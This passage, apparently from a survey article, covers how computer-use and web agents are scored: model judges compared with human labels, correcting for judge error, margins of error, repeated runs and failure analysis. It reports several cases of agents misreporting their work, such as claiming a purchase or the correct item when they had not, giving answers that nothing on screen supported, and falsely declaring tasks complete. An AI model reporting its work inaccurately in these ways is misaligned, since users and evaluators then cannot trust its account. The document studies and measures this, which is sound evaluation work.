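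WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message because agents sometimes report things they haven't done. For the same reason, entrants to the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, which uses WebJudge, are told to leave all of the agent's words out of the action history. The drawback is that when the task is a question, the judge can check whether the agent reached the right page but not whether it gave the right answer.

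*GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the record of an attempt into subtasks. One model makes the split using only the actions, without screenshots. A second looks at the actions and screenshots of each subtask and returns "success", "partial" or "fail", with the cause of any error and a suggested correction. A third combines these reports into one verdict. The last stage matters because agents can recover from a failed subtask. When Zhai and colleagues replaced it with a rule that failed the whole attempt if any subtask was unsuccessful, the share of true successes that GUIDE recognised fell from 93.62% to 69.28%.

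In a test on 932 human-labelled episodes from an e-commerce platform, the AI judge GUIDE agreed with the labels on 95.80% of episodes and WebJudge on 90.45%. On episodes of 50 to 80 steps, the figures were 93.2% and 75.0%. Those percentages are consistent with a group of only 44 episodes, in which case GUIDE would have matched the labels on eight more episodes than WebJudge.

Agents succeeded in 18.2% of those long episodes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right 81.8% of the time, more often than WebJudge. Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is, just as type accuracy does for an agent that always clicks.

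### Judges and checkers against experts

Precision and recall measure a judge's two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the episodes the judge passes that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that it passes. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 1,302 episodes from four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled the episodes for success, side effects and repeated actions. On a subset with a second annotator, the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

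The table compares some of the judges with the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers, in per cent:

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o, final accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, final accessibility tree | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| NNetNav, summary of changes between screens | 52.5 | 82.4 |

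None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the episodes each one passed were failures. The checkers passed fewer failed episodes but rejected 44% of the successful ones. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name.

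The judges often erred by accepting the agent's claims. One agent was asked to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one. The judge, which couldn't see the screen, repeated the claim and marked the attempt as a success. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

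Judges were much worse at detecting harmful side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged an episode for them, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Both kinds of error changed the agents' scores on WebArena. These are the success rates, in per cent, according to each scorer:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
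| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The judge's scores were all too high and the checkers' were all too low, but both wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The checkers also put Claude only 1.3 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, instead of 21.8.

### Online-Mind2Web and the fall from WebVoyager

By early 2025, some web agents had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites that uses a model judge. Xue and colleagues suspected that these scores were too high and built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares their verdicts with WebJudge's, in per cent:

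| Agent | Success, human judges | Success, WebJudge with GPT-4o | Success, WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 27.0 |

Xue, Qi and colleagues write in a blog post about the benchmark that the makers of Browser Use had claimed a success rate of 89%. Human judges found that it succeeded on 30% of the new tasks, slightly less than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

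WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts on average. Its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 3.8 points on average, but by nine points for Claude Computer Use 3.7. WebJudge understated all six agents' success rates with o4-mini as the underlying model and overstated them all with GPT-4o.

The fall from 89% to 30% has at least two causes. First, the WebVoyager tasks were easier. A basic agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. Second, WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer and often accepts false claims in it.

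In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by rescoring the same WebVoyager runs with a different judge. The success rate of Fara-7B, a small web agent, dropped from 74.6% to 37.9%, and that of an agent built on GPT-5 dropped from 90.6% to 71.0%. Changing the judge alone therefore lowered the scores by about 37 and 20 points.

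### Newer judges

Rosset and colleagues used their own judge, the Universal Verifier, for rescoring. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did, so that it can't fit them to the agent's behaviour. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for side effects.

The Universal Verifier returns a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and an outcome score, which records whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but lacks the password to log in can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

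The researchers compared judges with human outcome labels on two sets of Fara-7B episodes, 140 from a benchmark called WebTailBench and 106 from Online-Mind2Web. The table shows the percentage of successes that each judge failed and the percentage of failures that it passed:

| Judge and model | WebTailBench, successes failed | WebTailBench, failures passed | Online-Mind2Web, successes failed | Online-Mind2Web, failures passed |
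|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 24 | 45 | 12 | 60 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 33 | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 57 | 7 | 29 | 26 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 | 31 | 8 |

The Universal Verifier rarely judged a failure to be a success, but it judged almost a third of the successes to be failures. Giving WebJudge a newer model mostly made it stricter. The accuracy figures imply that the Online-Mind2Web set contains only about 17 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the rate in the fourth column by about six points.

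After the annotators had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have missed real errors the first time, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. Either way, human labels are an imperfect standard. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench episodes that the benchmark's experts had marked as successes, and considered eight to be failures.

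GUIDE reached a precision of 89.21% on AgentRewardBench, compared with 82.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. Zhai and colleagues don't report recall on that test, and a strict judge can have high precision while rejecting many real successes. WebJudge with o4-mini rejected so many successes on AgentRewardBench that its success rates differed from the experts' by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the rule-based checkers.

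A programmed checker is still better than a model judge when it can read the app's state. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. Its checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. Some of the judge's errors came from results that looked right on the screen but were slightly wrong in the file.

Judges have more trouble with more detailed questions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet label 150 attempts, and the labels included whether the agent, the checker or a broken task caused a failure. The two models disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74 cases, which people had to settle. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* has to answer even more detailed questions about every step: which subgoals the agent is working on, whether they are feasible, and whether the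 step makes progress.

### How judge errors shift a score

A judge's errors affect a success rate in the same way as a checker's. Suppose an agent really completes 40% of its tasks, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also passes 15% of failures. The measured rate is

$$0.40 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.15 = 0.45$$

If $r$ is the share of successes that the judge recognises, $p$ is the share of failures that it passes and $m$ is the measured rate, the true rate $s$ is

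$$s = \frac{m - p}{r - p} = \frac{0.45 - 0.15}{0.90 - 0.15} = 0.40$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true success rate below 60% and understates any above it. It also shrinks differences between agents, so a real lead of 10 points appears as 7.5.

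The judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. When the agent succeeds on 40% of attempts, 80% of the attempts this judge passes are real successes. When the agent succeeds on 10%, only 40% of the attempts it passes are real successes. A precision figure from one benchmark therefore doesn't apply to another with harder tasks.

To estimate $r$ and $p$ for the correction, an evaluator needs a sample of episodes with verdicts from both humans and the model judge. The human verdicts must be correct, and $r$ must be greater than $p$. The judge's error rates must also be the same on the sample as on the episodes being scored, although the success rates can differ.

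Estimating $r$ and $p$ adds uncertainty. If the sample contains $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures and the judge scores $n$ new episodes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(r-p)^2}\left(\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{(1-s)^2\,p(1-p)}{n_f} + \frac{s^2\,r(1-r)}{n_s}\right)$$

With 300 new episodes and a labelled sample of 100 successes and 100 failures, the agent in the example would have a corrected rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If people judged 200 of its episodes instead, the margin would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must get at least 85.4% of each right to beat the same amount of human labelling, even with unlimited episodes to score.

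The correction is more useful if one labelled sample can serve many agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every agent, and the WebArena results above suggest that they aren't. If they were, the judge should overstate the weakest agent's score the most. But the GPT-4o judge overstated the score of Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.0 for Claude and 19.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. Each agent attempted fewer than 80 of these tasks, so chance may explain some of the differences, but 19.3 points is about 15 episodes.

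Correcting scores this way can give inconsistent or impossible results, as it does for the rescored WebVoyager runs. Applying the error rates from the two labelled sets to Fara-7B's Universal Verifier score of 37.9% gives a true success rate of 55% or 49%, depending on the set. Applying them to its score of 74.6% from WebVoyager's own judge gives 95% or 52%. That judge's $r$ and $p$ are only about 0.3 apart, so small errors in either change the result a lot. For the GPT-5 agent, all four calculations give more than 100%, so the judges' error rates on Fara-7B's episodes clearly don't apply to GPT-5's attempts at these tasks.

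### Right-looking answers without evidence

An agent can also give a plausible answer without looking it up. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to report what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but its search had returned only loosely related pages, such as one on "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement never appeared on its screen.

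EVIDENT has 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each one, annotators listed the information an agent must see to justify an answer, without requiring particular pages or clicks. A model judge then decides three things for each task $t$: whether the answer seems to complete the task, $s(t)$, whether the required evidence appeared on the agent's screens, $e(t)$, and whether that evidence supports the answer's main claims, $g(t)$. Each is 1 or 0. Over $N$ tasks, the strictest score is

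$$\text{grounded success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t s(t)\,e(t)\,g(t)$$

Here are the results for three commercial agents on the 70 English tasks, in per cent:

| Agent | Seems complete | And saw the evidence | And claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.14 | 70.00 | 55.71 |
| Claude | 80.00 | 57.14 | 35.71 |
| GPT | 70.00 | 61.43 | 51.43 |

Claude scores ten points higher than GPT on apparent success but almost 16 points lower on supported answers. A judge that checked only whether answers seemed good would rank Claude above GPT, even though Claude's answers were less often supported by what it saw.

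The judge first writes down the evidence visible in each screenshot, then judges from those notes. It agreed with human labels on 91.27% of a sample of 126 episodes. In a separate comparison, agreement was 89% to 97% with this method, depending on episode length, and 58% to 72% when judging directly from the images.

An unsupported answer may still be true, and Nam and colleagues accept that their standard may undervalue reasonable common-sense inference. They argue that the standard suits their tasks because an agent can't know today's prices or availability from memory. When a question's answer never changes, a user might care only whether the answer is correct.

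### Asking people which agent did better

People can compare two attempts instead of deciding whether one succeeded. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user writes a task, and two unnamed agents carry it out on identical cloud computers. The user watches both and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works for open-ended requests because nobody has to define success in advance.

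The researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents and turned them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If agents A and B have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the model's estimate of the chance that users prefer A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a score of 1167 and Operator fourth with 1064, so users would be expected to prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator about 64% of the time. The scores are relative, so an agent can win by failing less badly than its opponent. Users therefore also marked whether each attempt was correct, and the top two agents were correct only about 52% of the time.

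Users voted mainly on correctness, but they also valued partial progress and recovery from mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Faster and shorter attempts had no consistent advantage when both agents were correct.

The rankings differed from those of fixed benchmarks. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, had a reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified but was correct on 41.8% of users' tasks and ranked fifth, with only 110 votes. It often used code where clicking would have worked better, and some of the resulting errors weren't visible in the replay that users watched.

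*BrowserArena* runs similar comparisons on the open web and also collects human feedback on individual steps. That feedback showed where agents repeatedly got stuck, including on captchas and pop-up banners, which a vote for the better agent wouldn't reveal.

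## What a reliable evaluation must fix, measure and report

A success rate describes an agent in one particular set-up, which includes its prompt, the actions it may use, the apps it faces and the script that scores it. Changing the set-up can move the score as much as changing the model does. A reliable evaluation therefore goes in this order:

1. Fix the tasks, starting states, app versions, screen size, prompts, action space, step limit and scoring code, and publish them.
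2. Test the scorer on known successes, known failures and an agent that does nothing.
3. Run every agent on the same tasks, more than once, and save all screenshots and raw outputs.
4. Report task success first, with its margin of error, and use step scores to explain it.

An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the results can favour one agent, even without meaning to. The choice matters because one reading of the 14% rule accepts six times as much of the screen as another.

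### How far the set-up moves a score

Im and colleagues kept the model GPT-4.1 fixed and varied the program around it. The model completed 4.72% of MobiBench's tasks when given only a plain screenshot, and 42.72% when given a screenshot with numbered tags, a text description of the elements and summaries of its earlier steps.

The action space also affects scores. In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a phone agent on 215 tasks in simulated apps, with and without tools that call an app's functions directly. The table shows this result and some effects of reasoning. The first two rows give step success and the others task success, all in per cent.

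| Change | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched off | MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, GUI Odyssey | 56.56 | 70.31 |
| Reasoning switched off | MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, CAGUI (Chinese apps) | 65.32 | 63.80 |
| Prompt asks for reasoning | GPT-4.1 mini, MobiBench | 24.61 | 32.68 |
| Prompt asks for reasoning | GPT-4.1, MobiBench | 42.72 | 40.94 |
| App tools added | OpenMobile-2-27B, MobileGym++ Bench | 57.2 | 67.0 |

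The MiMo-VL results come from Qu and colleagues, who used each model's recommended prompt. This is often fairer than giving every model the same prompt, because a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. Evaluators should tune any prompts on separate tasks. Im and colleagues chose their best set-up on the same 508 tasks they used to score it, so its reported score of 42.72% may be slightly too high.

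### Testing the scorer

The known successes should include unusual ways of completing the task and harmless differences in wording, and the known failures should include near misses, such as a note reading "Paris to Boston". The do-nothing agent declares each task complete. If it passes a task, the checker is faulty or the task began in the requested state.

*MobileBench-OL* compared its scorer with human verdicts on all 1,080 attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The scorer marked 22 of the 556 successes as failures and 5 of the 524 failures as successes, which gave a success rate of 49.91% instead of 51.48%. These error rates, about 4% and 1%, are much lower than those of most model judges. But they come from one agent, and the scorer might be less accurate on another that makes different mistakes.

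A small sample can miss a fault. A scorer that wrongly passes 10% of failures still has a 4% chance of correctly rejecting all 30 failures in a sample ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$).

### The margin of error

If an agent completes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9.1 percentage points on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 5.1 points on OSWorld's 369. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

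The margin of error accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen for the test. It doesn't account for scorer errors or for differences between the test tasks and what users want done. It is also too small when tasks come in groups, such as several in the same app, because an agent that can't operate the app may fail all of them.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose Agent A completes 66 of 116 tasks and Agent B completes 56, a lead of 8.6 points. If the agents had faced different tasks, the margin on that lead would be 12.8 points, so it could easily be chance. When they face the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Tasks that both complete or both fail don't help to separate them, so the comparison depends on the rest:

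| | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | Lead and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with similar strengths | 52 | 14 | 4 | 46 | 8.6 ± 7.0 points |
| Agents with different strengths | 36 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 8.6 ± 11.8 points |

If only A succeeds on $b$ tasks and only B on $c$, the margin is approximately

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the $b+c$ tasks at least this unevenly, which is about 3% in the first row and 20% in the second. A's lead is therefore convincing only in the first row, although both rows have the same totals. Readers can't run this test unless a paper publishes the outcome of every task.

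Comparing many agents produces some false positives. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and at the 5% significance level about two of those pairs would appear to differ even if all ten agents were equally good.

### Repeated runs

Two agents with the same average success rate of 80% can differ in reliability. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task succeeds in all five runs on about 33% of tasks ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), while an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks does so on 80%. A user can learn which tasks to give the second agent, but has to check the first one's work every time.

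Real agents can resemble either one. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. The model solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, for an average success rate of 87.2%. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, it would be expected to solve only about 50% of them five times in a row, but it solved 84%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

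An agent's average score can also stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface controls, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks. Yet 17.3% of the outcomes changed, with 24 tasks going from success to failure and 24 from failure to success.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the chance that repeated runs of a task all succeed. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimated chance that $k$ runs all succeed is

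$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The paper attributes inconsistent results to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour. If a task has mixed outcomes, its instructions may therefore need to be clearer.

Many papers instead report the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in several attempts. The larger version of OpenMobile-2 completed 79.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks on average and 90.5% at least once in three attempts. The higher figure matters to a user only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked and the failed attempts did no harm.

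Repeating tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Let $v_b$ be the variance between tasks and $v_w$ the variance between runs of the same task. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the margin on the average score is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{v_b + v_w/k}{n}}$$

For Sonnet, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* gives a between-task variance of $v_b = 0.143$ and a within-task variance of $v_w = 0.040$. At these values, running each of 116 tasks five times would lower the margin of error only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Using the same number of runs on 580 different tasks would lower it to 3.5. Repeats help more in a paired comparison, where differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

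### Detours inside a successful run

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) look at what happens before an agent reaches its goal. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten phone apps. They mapped 2,909 screens and the actions that link them, then used AI evaluators to match each step of a run to the map. A step can follow a route to the goal, change nothing, leave the known routes (a deviation) or return to one (a recovery).

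The deviation rate is the share of steps that are deviations, not counting waiting and declaring completion. Recovery ability measures whether the agent returns after a deviation and how quickly. Deviation $i$ is scored $1/l_i$ if the agent returns after $l_i$ steps, and 0 if it never returns. Recovery ability is the average of these scores over all deviations.

In the notes task, an agent that opens the search page by mistake, goes straight back and then saves the note has one deviation in six counted steps, or 17%. Its recovery ability is 1, but would be 0.33 if it needed three steps to get back.

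Across 11 models, 51.24% of the 1,294 successful runs contained a deviation or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.91%, but the lowest recovery ability, about 0.45. This doesn't prove that Sol is worse at recovering, because its few mistakes may have happened in harder places. With detailed instructions, it deviated on 12% of steps, compared with 51% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A fair test of recovery would start both agents from the same wrong screen.

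The map probably misses some valid routes as well. It has 3,116 links, and connecting all the screens within each app would take at least 2,899. An agent that takes an unmapped shortcut could therefore be marked as deviating.

### Stopping too early or too late

*MobileBench-OL* sorts unsuccessful attempts by how they ended. In an early termination, the agent declares the task complete without meeting all the conditions. In an overdue termination, it meets them but keeps going until it runs out of steps. Everything else is a failure. These are the results on the 310 basic tasks, in per cent:

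| Agent | Success | Early termination | Overdue termination | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.97 | 17.42 | 2.26 | 19.35 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.77 | 18.39 | 7.42 | 27.42 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.45 | 53.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

UI-TARS-7B and Mobile-Agent-V2 have almost the same success rate but need different improvements. UI-TARS-7B would reach a 54.19% success rate if it always recognised when it had finished. Every unsuccessful attempt by Mobile-Agent-V2 ended with a false declaration of success. The category name "Early" is slightly misleading, because the category also includes an agent that saves "Paris to Boston" and then stops.

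### Supplying one correct part

To find out why an agent fails, an evaluator can give it one correct part of the solution and score it again. If success rises sharply when the agent receives the position of each target, poor grounding was causing failures. If success rises when the agent receives a list of the steps, the problem was planning.

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added written plans to OSWorld's instructions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.81% of the tasks without a plan and between 27.59% and 30.79% with one, depending on the plan's source. Plans from the model o3 helped more than plans written by people. Even with the best plans, the agent failed more than two thirds of the tasks, so it either couldn't carry out the plans or needed ones that adapted to what happened on the screen.

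The same agent gains much more from step-by-step help on recorded screens. On AndroidControl, Qu and colleagues found that its step success was 69.09% with only the goal and 93.04% with an instruction for each step. These low-level instructions eliminated about three quarters of its errors, but they also supply the action type and the target, so the gain doesn't come from help with planning alone.

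Replacing part of an agent with a better model, as Wang and colleagues did in *MMBench-GUI*, is easier than supplying the right answer at every step. But this measures the difference between two imperfect components, so it can't show how much perfect grounding would add.

The evaluator also needs a control run without help. In the *ComponentBench* example, 24 of GPT-5 mini's 132 failures became successes on a second run with nothing changed. An evaluator who reran only the failed tasks with a supplied plan could have credited the plan with fixing that 18%. Some tasks may also need both a better plan and better aim, so supplying only one would not fix them.

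Labelling failures takes less work. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) asks an AI model to attribute each failure to planning, grounding or both, to the agent's software, or to the app or evaluator, and to cite a step as evidence. It treats a suspected scoring error as a hypothesis for a separate audit. This is sensible because a label is only a judgement about the cause, which can be tested by supplying the missing part.

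### Steps, cost and time

*MobileBench-OL* also reports a step ratio, which compares the agent's steps with the number a person needs. Averages over all attempts can mislead, because an agent that gives up immediately looks efficient. It is better to compare two agents' steps and time only on the tasks both completed.

For cost, a useful figure is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, which gives the cost per completed task. Here are some of the GPT-4.1 set-ups that Im and colleagues tested:

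| Set-up | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description of the screen only | 27.17% | $0.034 | $0.12 |
| Tagged screenshot and text | 32.68% | $0.062 | $0.19 |
| The same, with a summary written before each action takes effect | 41.93% | $0.122 | $0.29 |
| The same, with the summary written afterwards | 42.72% | $0.156 | $0.36 |
| The last set-up, with the model checking its own actions | 38.19% | $0.233 | $0.61 |

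Writing the summary afterwards helped the agent complete only four more of the 508 tasks and raised the cost by 27%. Self-checking cost more and did harm, because it corrected 80 wrong actions but made 127 right ones wrong. Cost per success excludes what a failure costs the user, which could be far more than a few cents if the agent orders the wrong item.

Times are comparable only if the agents run on similar hardware and connections. The evaluator should also state whether an agent can send several actions at once.

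### Test tasks in the training data

A high score may partly reflect memory if the agent trained on the test tasks or close copies. Yan and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to compare 7,718 training instructions with AndroidWorld's tasks. They found no exact copies and no instructions with a similarity above 0.9, while 86 (1.11%) had a similarity above 0.7.

That percentage is hard to interpret because it counts training instructions instead of test tasks. The 86 instructions could all resemble one test task, or each could resemble a different one of the 116. It would be more informative to find the closest training instruction for each test task, have a person read the closest pairs, and report the score again without the affected tasks.

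An agent may score higher in apps it was trained on, even when no test task has leaked into its training data. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on 15 apps, it completed 73.7% of test tasks in those apps and 60.7% in others. Training on 53 apps, with the same amount of data, raised the completion rate in unfamiliar apps to 67.5%. Some of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar apps may come from differences in difficulty. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* reduces that problem by testing the same kinds of task in AndroidWorld's original apps and in new ones.

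### Shared scoring tools

If every laboratory writes its own scoring script, part of the difference between two papers' scores will come from the scripts. Qu and colleagues' GUIEvalKit runs more than 30 models on five sets of phone recordings. It converts their outputs to a common list of actions and calculates type accuracy, step success and two episode scores.

Even a shared evaluation tool has rules that affect scores. GUIEvalKit excludes any step on which the model predicts an action that the model and the benchmark don't both support, and Qu and colleagues report a score only if at least 95% of steps remain. If the excluded steps would otherwise count as wrong, excluding them can raise a score by up to five points. Qu and colleagues also exclude app-opening steps on AndroidControl, so their scores on that benchmark aren't comparable with scores that include those steps.

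A common script also can't prevent copying mistakes. In their results table, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and UI-TARS-2B have identical type accuracy and step success, to two decimal places, on five of six tests. Someone probably copied one model's results into the other's row. Publishing the raw outputs would let others recalculate the scores, and publishing the script allows audits like the one of GUI-R1.

### A specimen report

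The agent Kestrel-2, its predecessor Kestrel-1 and all the numbers below are invented.

| Item | Result for Kestrel-2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Set-up | 120 tasks in 15 phone apps with fixed versions and starting data; 1080 × 2400 screen; 40-step limit; no app tools; prompt and scoring code published |
| Scorer test | Failed 3 of 100 known successes and passed 1 of 100 known failures; do-nothing agent scored 0% |
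| Task success, average of five runs | 62.0% ± 7.4 points |
| Lead over Kestrel-1 on the same tasks | 7.0 ± 4.6 points |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 45% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% |
| Unsuccessful attempts | 19% early termination, 5% overdue termination, 14% failure |
| Successful runs with a deviation or loop | 41% |
| Recorded steps | Type accuracy 88%, grounding accuracy 76%, step success 79% |
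| COMPLETE predicted too soon | 3.5% of recorded steps before the last |
| Gain with correct targets supplied | 3 ± 4 points |
| Gain with a correct plan supplied | 14 ± 5 points |
| Efficiency | 1.3 times a person's steps on successful runs; $0.21 and three minutes per attempt |
| Leakage | 6 tasks resemble training tasks; 60.5% success on the other 114 |

Kestrel-2 completes about three fifths of the tasks. Correcting for the scorer's errors changes its score only slightly, from 62% to (0.62 − 0.01)/(0.97 − 0.01), or 63.5%. Its lead over Kestrel-1 is smaller than the margin of error on its own score, but the lead is still convincing because the comparison is paired. The six possibly leaked tasks raise Kestrel-2's score by only 1.5 points.

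When tasks are repeated, Kestrel-2 succeeds every time on fewer than half of them and only sometimes on another 35%. A completed task costs about $0.34, excluding the cost of checking the work.

A correct plan adds far more to the agent's score than correct targets, which add only about three points, perhaps because the agent usually detects a missed tap and tries again. Developers who looked only at the step scores might still decide to improve its targeting, since it misses almost a quarter of its targets.

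The early terminations also suggest that Kestrel-2 has trouble judging what remains to be done. If a typical task has six steps before the last, a 3.5% chance of stopping at each would end about 19% of attempts early ($1 - 0.965^6 \approx 0.19$), which matches the observed share. Kestrel-2's makers should therefore work on planning and stopping first. They should then test the next version on new tasks, because they will have used these 120 to decide what to fix.
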